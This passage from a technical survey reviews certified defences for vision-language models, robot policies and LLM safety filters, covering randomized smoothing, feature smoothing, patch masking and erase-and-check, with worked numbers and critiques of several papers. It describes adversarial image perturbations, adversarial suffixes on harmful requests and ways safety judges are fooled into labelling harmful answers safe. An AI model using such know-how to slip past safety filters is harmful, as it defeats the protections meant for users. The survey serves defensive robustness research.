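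Feng and colleagues estimate both rates from a small set of human-labelled answers and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates, which can be large. With only 50 labelled harmful answers, a measured miss rate of 30% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The labelled answers must also resemble the ones the judge will see later, and attacks make this hard to ensure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests, most of them produced under attack. The judges' accuracy depended on the attack, the topic and the model that wrote the answer. For plain harmful requests, for example, one widely used judge agreed with the human labels on 45% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of answers from a larger Gemma model. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were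 wrong.

Judges are more accurate on ordinary traffic than these figures suggest. The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the easy refusals. The variation between attacks and models is more relevant, because a correction measured on one set of answers may be wrong for another.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Direct attacks on the answers made some judges label every harmful answer safe. Such a judge's labels contain no information about p, so no correction can recover p from them.

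Whether this matters depends on which picture the operator certifies, because the smoothing proof needs p only at that picture. If the operator knows the picture is clean, they need the judge's error rates on answers to noisy copies of it. The certificate then covers actual harm for every attacked version within the radius, even if the attack confuses the judge. A picture from a stranger may already contain an attack, in which case the operator needs the judge's error rates under that attack and is unlikely to know them.

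A weaker certificate needs no assumption about the judge. Because the judge is part of the base model, smoothing guarantees that its majority label stays the same within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(q), which is 0.72 in the example. This holds even if the judge is very inaccurate, but "harmless" then means only that the judge would label the answer harmless.

### What the user receives

With two classes, the certified output is just the word "harmless" or "harmful", which doesn't answer the user's question. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed system produces a different type of output from the original model. The user receives the first answer from the winning group when answers are grouped, and a robot receives a command.

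If the label is "harmless", an operator could show the user one of the answers, but the certificate covers the majority label, not that particular answer. In the example with q = 0.925, an attack of ℓ2 size 0.5 could raise the share of answers labelled harmful from 7.5% to 33%. For a stricter guarantee, the operator can raise the decision threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.99, so that at most 1% of answers are labelled harmful. This reduces the certified radius from 1.60 to 0.44, even if the judge labels the answers to all 10,000 noisy copies harmless.

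The operator could also have the judge check the chosen answer and withhold it if the label is "harmful". This filter works without smoothing, and it blocks every answer the judge labels harmful, however the image is changed. If the operator already filters every answer, a certificate about labels adds little protection against harm. It does limit how many harmless answers an attacker can get blocked, and it measures how much the image can change before the language model's refusals under noise may fail. To guarantee more about actual harm, the operator needs the judge's error rates.

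### The experiment on LLaVA 1.6

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 9B as the judge, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. They used 40 harmful requests from an earlier attack study, including requests for instructions on robbing a bank and running a cryptocurrency scam. They added noise only to the accompanying picture. The correct outcome was always a "harmless" answer, usually a refusal.

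The judge saw only the answer, not the request or the picture. That is enough to judge a long set of instructions, but whether a short reply such as "Yes, that would work" is harmful depends on the question. Seferis and colleagues expect a strong judge to be nearly perfect, but they report no measured error rate for Gemma 2.

The average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. Of the four requests plotted individually, one could not be certified because the model mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy pictures. The operator can detect such a case from a handful of noisy copies of the picture and skip the full run.

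They also derived a law for how the radius depends on the number of copies. Averaged over many inputs, the radius from n copies is roughly the following fraction of the radius from unlimited copies:

$$1-1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here z depends only on the failure probability and is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. The law comes from approximating the Clopper–Pearson bound as p − z√(p(1 − p)/n) and calculating how much the subtracted term shortens the radius. The relative loss varies with p, and 1.64 is a typical coefficient for p above 0.7. Calculated exactly, the coefficient is about 2.5 at p = 0.7, 1.3 at p = 0.9 and 1.6 at p = 0.99.

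The table compares the law with the largest radius that a unanimous vote could give at σ = 0.5. It also lists the running times on four A100 GPUs. The last running time is an extrapolation from the one above it.

| Noisy copies | Share of ideal radius, by the law | Largest possible radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 0.57 | 1.6 s |
| 100 | 46% | 0.75 | 2.8 s |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1.23 | 38 s |
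| 10,000 | 95% | 1.60 | about 6 min |

The measurements agree well with the law. On average, the radius with 100 copies was about half the radius with 10,000 and about 60% of the radius with 1,000. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 15% when going from 10,000 copies to between 80 and 100. The law also held for σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, for another model (Llama 3.2 11B) and for a second set of images.

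Cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 makes certification practical, but it also halves the radius. Seferis and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, which is hard to accept. Using fewer copies makes most sense for an operator who needs only a small radius. Running time hardly changes up to about 50 copies because the processors handle them in parallel. On a busy public service, other users' requests would compete for that capacity.

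The bigger problem is that the certificates rule out only much smaller versions of the attack. Seferis and colleagues present their results as a provable defence against the image attack from the earlier study. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, ran that attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Changing every value in a 336 × 336 image by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 36.5, about 23 times the largest radius in the table.

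The harmful requests also fit poorly with a small ℓ2 budget, which suits a third party who tampers with an honest user's picture. The same method would apply to that case, but the prompts should then be ordinary questions.

### Long answers and reasoning

Certifying an answer of 300 tokens with 1,000 copies means generating 300,000 tokens, each of which takes one pass through the language model. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if that takes 10,000 tokens per copy, it adds 10 million tokens to the total. Longer texts also take up more memory on the processor, so fewer copies can run in parallel.

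For reasoning models, the natural choice is to vote only on the final answer. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that answers questions about medical scans, extracting the answer from each response and ignoring the reasoning. Two responses can then count as the same vote even if one identifies a tumour for the right reasons and the other guesses, so the certificate doesn't cover the explanation a doctor would read.

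Pramana and colleagues describe the full smoothing procedure but report no certified radii, and they say certification takes a lot of computation for large models. Their main result compares uncertified accuracy under one type of image attack, which was 84.45% for their model and about 25% for a model without adversarial training.

### Agents and robots that act in steps

An agent sees a new picture after every action and needs a new certificate each time. At 38 seconds per certificate, certifying 50 steps takes about 32 minutes. The failure probabilities also add up, so 50 certificates at α = 0.001 leave up to a 5% chance that at least one is false. To keep the total at 0.1%, each certificate needs α = 0.00002, which requires 57% more copies for the same radius when the vote is unanimous.

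If every step has a valid certificate and the world responds to each command in the same way, the certificates combine into a guarantee for the whole task. An attack within the radius can't change the first command, so the robot ends up in the same place as it would have without the attack. The same reasoning applies to each later command. After an uncertified step, the guarantee no longer holds, because the attacked robot may see different scenes from then on.

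Seferis and colleagues did not test their method on robots. Many robot models output continuous movements, such as how far to turn each joint, rather than choosing from a list of commands, and two such outputs almost never match exactly. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng et al., 2026) provides a certificate for these models. It covers an attacker who can alter the picture in any way inside one small square, for instance by putting a printed sticker in the scene.

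Their method covers parts of the picture instead of adding noise. It uses a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one of them completely hides any square of the permitted size. For each camera picture it does the following:

1. Apply one mask and compute the robot's movement.
2. Add each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and compute the movement again.
3. If all of these movements are close enough to the first one, carry out the first one and certify the step.
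4. Otherwise, try again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must hide the sticker, and with that mask the model gives the same output as if the sticker had never been there. The robot's movement is therefore close to one that the attacker could not have influenced. Unlike randomized smoothing, this argument involves no chance. With 64 masks, a number that Lu and colleagues tested, a step takes between 66 and 4,161 runs of the model.

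Lu and colleagues set the tolerance for "close enough" by recording how much masking changes the robot's movements in ordinary episodes. They chose it so that a new episode without an attack would fail the test at most half of the time. A looser tolerance would certify more episodes, but each certificate would guarantee less. Staying close to an uninfluenced movement guarantees that the robot completes its task only if we also assume that any sequence of movements within the tolerance succeeds.

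In simulation, four robot models under patch attacks completed 83.5% to 94% of their tasks with this defence, and 62% to 94% with every step certified. On a real robot arm, with only ten trials, the success rate was 90% without an attack, 40% under attack and 60% with the defence. In 30% of the trials, the robot succeeded with every step certified.

These certified rates depend on the attacks that Lu and colleagues ran. Once the system certifies a step, the guarantee holds whatever the sticker looks like. But the system may not certify a step under a new attack, and a sticker designed to make the movements disagree could lower the rate. By contrast, the certifier computes an image classifier's certified accuracy on clean images, and that accuracy holds for every attack within the radius.

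### Average-case guarantees

Some researchers use "certification" for a statement about typical inputs. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language for describing large families of prompts, including driving scenes for vision-language models. The certifier draws prompts at random from the family and bounds how often the model misbehaves. The test by Feng and colleagues also bounds a failure rate over a population of prompts.

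A low failure rate is useful when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the input. A model that fails on one prompt in a million still fails every time the attacker uses that prompt. Randomized smoothing also starts from a frequency, but it can turn that frequency into a worst-case guarantee because the system itself adds the noise.

The Retention Score, from the 2024 paper of that name, is supposed to combine the two. An image generator produces variations on a given picture, the vision-language model responds to a set of prompts about each one, and a judge estimates the probability that each answer is toxic. The image version of the score is the average of

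$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max(\text{probability non-toxic}-\text{probability toxic},\;0)$$

over all pictures and prompts. Its highest possible value is about 1.25. The paper's theorem states that no change to the original picture with an ℓ2 size below the score can make the answer toxic.

The proof doesn't establish this. It bounds the average over the generated pictures, and an average can stay above zero while the model gives toxic answers for many of them, or for the original. The proof also uses a result about functions smoothed with Gaussian noise, but the noise here goes into the generator, whereas the attacker changes the pixels that come out. A generator that ignored the noise and always returned the original picture would provide no smoothing. The model could still get a high score, even if a tiny change to the picture made its answer toxic.

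As a quick way to compare models, the score has some value. It ranked three open models in the same order as an actual attack did:

| Model | Average score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.58 | 42% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.51 | 50% |
| LLaVA | 0.24 | 58% |

Computing the score for LLaVA took 32.5 minutes, while the attack took 1,005 minutes. The ranking was less reliable within a single model. Among four groups of portraits, LLaVA scored lowest on pictures of men, although the attack succeeded least often on them.

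The score also works on closed models, since it is computed only from their answers. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 1.21. Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.25 with its content filter off and 1.25, near the maximum, at the strictest setting. Blocked responses counted as completely non-toxic, so the 1.25 largely reflects how much the filter blocked.

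## Certifying the image encoder's features

A certificate for a vision-language model's answer covers only one prompt, so every new question about a picture needs another full round of noisy copies. In LLaVA and similar designs, the image encoder is much smaller than the language model and finishes before the language model processes the prompt. An operator could therefore certify the encoder's output once per picture and use the result for every question about it.

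An encoder outputs vectors rather than classes, so there are no class votes to count. The certificate must instead bound how far the vector can move when the input is perturbed.

### Limiting how far an output can move

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, solved this for any output with a measure of distance, such as a vector, a picture or a box drawn around a face. Their method runs the base model on many noisy copies and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. (Finding this ball exactly can take too long, so in practice they return the output with the smallest median distance to the others.)

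The certificate uses the same half-space formula as ordinary smoothing. With σ = 0.5, any set of outputs that has a probability of 87% on the original picture still has a probability of at least 55% after the picture changes by 0.5 in ℓ2 norm. The certifier therefore draws fresh noisy copies of the original and measures the radius R of a ball around the centre that contains 87% of the outputs. On an attacked picture, this ball still holds more than half of the outputs, so the smallest ball that holds at least half of them has a radius of at most R. The two balls must overlap, because their shares of the outputs add up to more than 100%. Their centres are therefore at most 2R apart, or 3R with the approximate method.

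Kumar and Goldstein tested this on a face detector using 50 photographs. For attacks of ℓ2 size up to 0.5, the median guarantee was that the box on the attacked photograph would overlap the original box by at least 80%.

The guarantee is weaker for image features, which researchers usually compare by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The corresponding distance, 1 minus the similarity, obeys the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two, which raises the multiplier from 3 to 10. Suppose 87% of the noisy vectors have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the centre, and so a distance of at most 0.1. The attacked centre could then be at a distance of 1 from the original, which would make the two perpendicular.

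### Averaging the features

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, get a stronger bound by building the proof around cosine similarity. (Xia also led the 2024 work that split each image in two.) Their smoothed encoder scales the vector from each noisy copy to length 1 and outputs the average. The guarantee depends on a score S, which measures how steady the original encoder is under noise:

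$$S=\tfrac12\bigl(1+\text{average cosine similarity between noisy and clean features}\bigr).$$

S is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the vector, and one half if the noisy vectors are perpendicular to the clean one on average. For an attack of ℓ2 size ε below σΦ⁻¹(S), the similarity between the smoothed features of the attacked picture and the original features of the clean picture is at least

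$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

The proof treats S like a vote share. Instead of a vote of 0 or 1, each noisy copy gets a score between 0 and 1 based on how similar its vector is to the clean one. The worst-case argument for votes also works for averages of these scores, so the attack can't push the average score below Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ). Doubling this bound and subtracting 1 gives a bound on the average similarity. An average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1, so dividing by that length can't lower a positive similarity.

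Suppose σ = 0.5 and the noisy vectors have an average similarity of 0.8 to the clean one, so that S = 0.9.

| ℓ2 size of attack | Guaranteed similarity | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 37° |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 44° |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 56° |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 77° |
| 0.64 | 0 | 90° |

The guarantee ends at a radius of 0.64, the same radius as for an ordinary vote with p_A = 0.9. Xia and colleagues count an image as protected as long as the guaranteed similarity is at least 0.5. The certified radius is then σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), or 0.30 in this example, the same as for a vote with a decision threshold τ of 0.75.

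The first row shows that the bound is loose even without an attack. If noise scatters the vectors evenly around the clean one, their average points in the clean direction and the real similarity is 1. The bound doesn't reflect this because S measures only how far the vectors are from the clean one, not whether their errors cancel.

### A denoiser and a feature mapper

Encoders trained on clean pictures have a low S under heavy noise. Xia and colleagues raise it by adding two small networks, without changing the encoder's weights. One is a denoiser with about 10 million parameters, placed in front of the encoder as in denoised smoothing. It is trained both to restore the picture and to make the encoder's output match the features of the clean picture.

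The second network, a mapper, adds a correction to the encoder's output features. It is trained to bring noisy features closer to clean ones. Training also penalises changes to the features' overall statistics, and any correction when there is no noise. These penalties keep the corrected features close to those a language model or classifier normally receives from the encoder.

Xia and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, three encoders trained to match pictures with text. They trained the added networks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures from 50 classes, and certified 2,500 other pictures from the same classes with 10,000 noisy copies each. The table gives the results at σ = 0.5. The last three columns show the share of pictures certified at each radius with the added networks.

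| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | With added networks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

The added networks greatly increase the certified share, but it still drops quickly as the radius grows. At this noise level, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires an average similarity of 0.91 between noisy and clean features, and certifying a radius of 1 requires 0.993.

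These radii are also slightly too large, because Xia and colleagues describe no allowance for sampling error in S. The simplest correction at 99.9% confidence would subtract about 0.019 from S, lowering CLIP's average radius from 0.455 to roughly 0.38. A correction that accounts for how little the scores vary would reduce the radius by less.

### Certified features and attacked features

Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected features directly, with full access to the encoder and the added networks. They used two attacks, PGD and APGD, which follow the gradient to make the attacked features as different as possible from the clean ones. PGD uses a fixed step size, while APGD adjusts it during the attack. The table shows the share of pictures for which CLIP's features kept a similarity above 0.5.

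| ℓ2 size | Certified | Under PGD | Under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | at most 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | at most 0.8% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 4 | at most 0.8% | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | at most 0.8% | 79.8% | 5.4% |

At radius 1, the features of every tested picture withstood both attacks, although almost none has a certificate there. Part of this gap comes from the certificate, which allows for the worst encoder with the measured S, and part may come from the attacks. At radius 8, 79.8% of the pictures withstood PGD but only 5.4% withstood APGD, so testing with PGD alone would have greatly overestimated the encoder's robustness. For the median picture, the true limit lies between radius 0.375, where 72% of pictures have a certificate, and radius 8.

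The gap depends on the encoder too. APGD already broke EVA-CLIP's features for 43% of the pictures at radius 1, and EVA-CLIP also had the smallest certified radii.

### From features to classes and captions

A bound on similarity becomes a guarantee about a decision if the decision follows from similarity by a simple rule. In image-to-text retrieval, for example, the system returns the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Let z be the clean picture's vector, t_y the vector of the winning caption and t_k that of a rival, all of length 1. The boundary between the two captions consists of the directions that are equally similar to both. The largest similarity between z and any direction on this boundary is

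$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(z\cdot t_y-z\cdot t_k)^2}{2(1-t_y\cdot t_k)}} .$$

If the guaranteed similarity stays above γ for every rival caption, the attacked vector can't have crossed any boundary, so the chosen caption stays the same. The certified radius is therefore σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)), using the largest γ among the rivals.

The average similarity between noisy and clean features needed to certify a radius depends heavily on the winner's lead over its rivals. In the two invented examples below, the last column gives this similarity for a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5.

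| Example | Similarity to winner | Similarity to rival | Winner to rival | γ | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-separated classes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Two similar captions | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.9995 | 0.99999 |

For ImageNet, Xia and colleagues trained a small classification layer on the same 5,000 pictures, with one learned vector per class. With SigLIP 2 at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on the 50 classes was 81.3% at radius 0.5 and 64.0% at radius 1. An ordinary vote over classes, using the same encoder and added networks, gave 80.9% and 67.6% at those radii.

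For retrieval, Xia and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, and trained no extra layer. At σ = 0.25, SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of the clean pictures. Certified accuracy was 20.6% at radius 0.25 and 16.0% at radius 0.5. They attribute the difference from ImageNet to smaller margins, since many COCO captions describe similar scenes and the second-ranked caption often scores nearly as high as the first.

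Margins convincingly explain why captions are harder than classes, but not why the certified radii are so much larger for classes than for features. Xia and colleagues argue that a vector can move a long way without changing class. But 50 class directions are at best nearly perpendicular, which puts the boundary about 45° from a typical class and makes γ about 0.7, stricter than the 0.5 used for features. A more likely reason for the larger radii is that the ImageNet certificate covers the output of the trained layer, which is much steadier under noise than the shared features. The certifier then has to measure S again for each new layer, so different tasks can't share one certificate.

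The missing allowance for sampling error matters more here because S has to be extremely close to 1. With γ = 0.7, even 10,000 noisy copies with perfect scores could certify a radius of only about 1.08 at 99.9% confidence, which is less than the reported average of 1.14 for SigLIP 2. The ordinary vote did include an allowance, so the near-tie overstates how well the new method does against it.

The 16.0% on COCO is also puzzling because, at the same noise level, none of the ImageNet pictures kept a guaranteed similarity of even 0.5 at radius 0.5, and captions usually need a similarity much closer to 1. The difference between the two sets of pictures hardly seems enough to explain this, and the figure needs confirmation.

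A smoothed encoder can also help protect a classifier against altered training data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who can make limited changes to some of the few labelled examples an operator uses to build a classifier. Smoothing limits how quickly the features change with the input, and so how far each altered example can shift the classifier.

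### Why the guarantee stops before the answer

A language model has no simple rule like "pick the most similar caption", and nobody has a formula for the angle at which its answer changes. A guaranteed cosine similarity of 0.5 allows the feature vector to rotate by up to 60°, which might leave the answer unchanged or change it completely. Extending the certificate to the answer would require a proven limit on how much changes in the image vectors can affect the language model's output.

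Xia and colleagues therefore tested the whole model only with attacks. They put their smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5, with σ = 0.25 and 8 noisy copies per picture, and let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 16/255. The results are not certificates. Even if all 8 copies agreed perfectly, the lower bound on S at 99.9% confidence would be 0.42, and the guaranteed similarity would be negative. The attacks can also have an ℓ2 size of up to 36.5, over 100 times CLIP's average certified radius of 0.267 at this noise level.

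Smoothing worked well as a practical defence, however. The table shows the share of 100 pictures that LLaVA-1.5 captioned correctly. A caption counted as correct if another language model rated it similar enough to the caption that the unprotected model gave the clean picture. FARE and TeCoA are CLIP encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked pictures.

| Encoder | No attack | M-Attack | FOA | AttackVLM |
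|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Original, smoothed | 92% | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| FARE | 85% | 44% | 19% | 18% |
| TeCoA | 76% | 51% | 21% | 17% |

The attacks were designed to make the model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. M-Attack succeeded 93% of the time against the original encoder and 3% against the smoothed one. On a separate classification task with 500 pictures, the full defence raised accuracy under FOA from 3.8% to 87.2%. Most of this improvement came from the noise and averaging, which reached 70.4% without the denoiser or mapper. At double the attack budget, accuracy with the full defence dropped to 35.2%.

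The attackers had access to the encoder and the added networks, but Xia and colleagues ran the three attacks in their original best configurations. An attack that averaged its gradient over many random draws of the noise might do better.

The captioning results also show that feature similarity does not reliably predict whether the answer is correct. Under FOA, the average similarity between attacked and clean features was 0.67 for TeCoA and 0.59 for the smoothed encoder. Yet captions were correct 21% of the time with TeCoA and 65% with the smoothed encoder. Xia and colleagues suggest that training on attacked pictures shifts all of an encoder's features away from those the language model was trained to use. A certificate for similarity would not detect this shift, because it compares an encoder's features only with its own clean features.

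Smoothing only the encoder saves a lot of time because the language model writes just one answer. On a single processor, LLaVA-1.5 took 0.53 seconds per picture with one noisy copy, 0.89 seconds with 8 and 4.04 seconds with 64. At that rate, the 10,000 copies used for the feature certificates would take about nine minutes, but they need to be processed only once for each picture.

### Reusing noisy features for new CLIP prompts

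CLIP can classify pictures without a language model. A user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a picture of a ship", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the picture's vector. Changing the prompts gives a new classifier, which normally needs a new certificate.

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, first tried to reuse certificates from earlier prompts. If the top class under an old prompt has probability p_A, and the new prompt gives a different prediction on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the new certified radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ). But even prompts with almost identical text vectors often had very different values of p_A. Searching 70 old prompts for the best match to each image made certification only 1.32 times faster than certifying from scratch at σ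 = 0.25, and slightly slower at σ = 1.

Storing the image vectors worked much better. The vectors of the noisy copies don't depend on the prompt, so the certifier can save them and compare them with any new set of text vectors. This gives exactly the same certificate as the standard method. The first prompt still takes the full time, but with 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture, the time for a new prompt fell from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds, most of it spent reading from disk. For the largest encoder tested, certification for a new prompt became about 1,000 times faster.

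The saved vectors take up about 205 megabytes per picture at each noise level. Nirala and colleagues also tried fitting a Gaussian distribution to the vectors and drawing new ones from it, which needs only 8.4 megabytes and is 137 times faster than the standard method. The resulting radius was sometimes too large. Lowering p_A by 1% fixed this in their tests, but the radius is still only an estimate and can't be called certified without a bound on the error of the Gaussian fit.

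All of these radii look larger than they are because Nirala and colleagues add the noise after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides pixel values by roughly 0.27. A radius of 0.5 on their scale is about 0.13 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. They found that CLIP could be certified only to a very limited extent on ordinary pixel values, and suggested processing the images first. A denoiser like the one Xia and colleagues later used does this, and the stored vectors work just as well with a denoiser in front of the encoder.

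### Tuning prompts for medical images

Hospitals often have too few pictures to train a good denoiser, so *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, instead adapts the text prompts of CLIP-like medical models to noisy pictures. It replaces the words around each class name with trainable vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged. The few-shot version learns these vectors in about 40 seconds from 16 labelled pictures per class with added noise. The zero-shot version needs no labels. For each test picture, it makes 100 noisy copies and adjusts the vectors by one gradient step to make the model's averaged prediction more confident. The full method combines the two versions.

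The table shows certified accuracy on 500 pictures of colon tissue in nine classes. Each figure is the best of four noise levels.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 20.8% | 11.0% |
| Diffusion model as denoiser | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Few-shot prompts | 52.2% | 26.4% |
| Few-shot and zero-shot combined | 74.8% | 48.4% |

The combined method has the best results, but the smoothing theorem doesn't support them, because tuning the prompts on each image lets an attack change the base model. Sun and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose σ separately for each image. They solved it by certifying the choice of σ, but Hussein and colleagues have no such step.

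Tuning for confidence can also make the vote unanimous but uninformative. On a set of chest X-rays in three classes, the zero-shot version scored 33.4% both on clean pictures and at a certified radius of 0.5. A model that gave every picture the same answer would score about 33% if the classes were equally common.

The few-shot prompts stay fixed after training, so their certificates are valid. The prompts beat the diffusion model by 11 points at radius 0.5 and roughly match it at radius 1. They are also much faster, certifying a picture in 1.9 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 40 seconds for the diffusion model.

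## Certifying image and text changes together

The image certificates described so far assume a fixed prompt, so they don't cover an attacker who edits both the image and the text. Seferis and colleagues left open the problem of how to add noise to prompts. Randomly hiding or replacing words gives certificates for text, but they are much weaker than those for images.

### Random noise for text

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, study two kinds of noise for filters that label prompts harmful or harmless. Both corrupt each token independently with probability β. Masking replaces a corrupted token with a blank marker, and random replacement swaps it for another token from the vocabulary. The smoothed filter's score is the share of a prompt's corrupted copies that the base filter labels harmful. The attacker can change at most d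 tokens, which is the ℓ0 budget.

As with images, the proof compares each noisy copy's probability under the attacked input with its probability under the original. The ratio of these probabilities varies smoothly from copy to copy with Gaussian noise, but takes only a few values with text. Suppose a language has only two words, the prompt is one word, and the noise swaps it for the other word 40% of the time. The attacker replaces the prompt with the other word.

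| Word in the noisy copy | Probability, original prompt | Probability, attacked prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Attacker's word | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Suppose the base filter labels 80% of the noisy copies of the original prompt harmful. The worst filter that also labels 80% harmful gives that label first to the copies that the attack makes rarer. These are the copies that contain the original word, and they make up 60% of the total. The filter labels all of them harmful, plus half of the other copies to supply the remaining 20 percentage points. On the attacked prompt, copies with the original word make up only 40% of the total and half of the others make up 30%, so the same filter labels 0.4 + 0.3 = 70% harmful. Any other filter that labels 80% harmful on the original prompt does at least as well, so the certificate guarantees 70%.

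Chen and colleagues point out that this is a knapsack problem. Each group of copies is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attack. The goal is to fill a bag to a weight of exactly 0.8 with as little value as possible. If items can be split, as above, it is best to pack them in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first. A filter that always gives the same text the same label can't split an item, which can lead to a better bound. But the number of items can grow exponentially, so they allow splitting in their experiments.

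Masking leads to a very simple formula. If a noisy copy still shows one of the tokens that the attacker changed, it can't have come from the attacked prompt, so its ratio is 0. Only copies in which the noise has masked all d changed tokens could have come from either prompt, and these make up a share β^d of the total. The guaranteed share of harmful labels after the attack is therefore

$$p_A-(1-\beta^d),$$

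which can never exceed β^d. At β = 0.25, the limit is 25% for one changed token, 6.25% for two and 1.6% for three. Random replacement is at least as good in theory, but its advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. With 50,257 tokens, Chen and colleagues found the same certified radius for both kinds of noise in 11 of 12 settings.

A majority vote therefore can't certify even one changed token at β = 0.25. Chen and colleagues avoided this limit by setting the decision threshold τ far below one half. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If the filter flags none of a prompt's copies, the probability that it flags a noisy copy of that prompt is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6×10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence, and they used this value as τ. The smoothed filter then labels a prompt harmful if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies is flagged.

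With this threshold, β = 0.1 and a million copies per prompt, the average certified radius on 50 harmful requests was 2.02 changed tokens for a filter based on GPT-4o and 1.54 for Llama-3-8B. The results depend heavily on τ. The average radius over three filters with random replacement fell from 1.63 tokens to 0.79 at τ = 0.01, and to zero at τ = 0.1.

A certified radius can be too large, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues marked the words that made each request harmful and estimated that its meaning could survive at most 2.12 changes on average. In one test, GPT-4o filled in the masked words before the filter read the text, and the average certified radius rose to 2.76. GPT-4o could guess a harmful word from its context even when the word was gone, so some of these certificates probably guarantee that the filter will flag harmless text.

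### Erasing tokens instead of adding noise

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a method that certifies robustness to attacks that only add tokens, without using noise. To defend against a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the system runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions. If an attacker appends 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the system catches the attack whenever the filter would flag that request on its own.

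The certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore equals the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, whatever the length of the suffix. This accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. Longer suffixes require more checks, and each check adds a chance of mistakenly flagging a harmless prompt. When erasing up to 20 tokens, the system labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

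The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens anywhere. For a 50-token prompt and up to three added tokens, the method needs 4 checks if the tokens form a suffix and 20,876 if they can be scattered. Erasing also can't undo a replacement, because the original word is gone. Nor does it help against small pixel changes, since those can affect every part of the picture at once.

### Harmless parts that are harmful together

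Some inputs are harmful only in combination. In one example from Hateful Memes, a collection of captioned pictures, the caption "Look how many people love you" can be kind or cruel depending on the picture. A text filter and an image filter can both correctly label their own part safe even when the combination is cruel. A certificate therefore needs to cover the joint decision about the image and text, which certificates for the two separate filters don't cover.

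Certifying the joint decision separately against image changes and against text changes isn't enough either. Suppose a filter flags a meme if it finds a hostile cue in the picture or in the caption, and a particular meme has both. The filter still flags the meme if an attacker removes one cue, but not if the attacker removes both.

The same thing happens with smoothing. This example uses the two-word language again and adds a picture with Gaussian noise of σ = 1. The filter labels 80% of the noisy text-and-picture pairs harmful. The table gives the lowest share that it could still label harmful after each attack.

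| Attack | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Swap the word | 70.0% |
| Change the picture by 0.8 in ℓ2 | 51.7% |
| Both | 47.7% |

A majority vote is certified against each attack alone, but some filter with the same 80% score changes its decision when both happen together.

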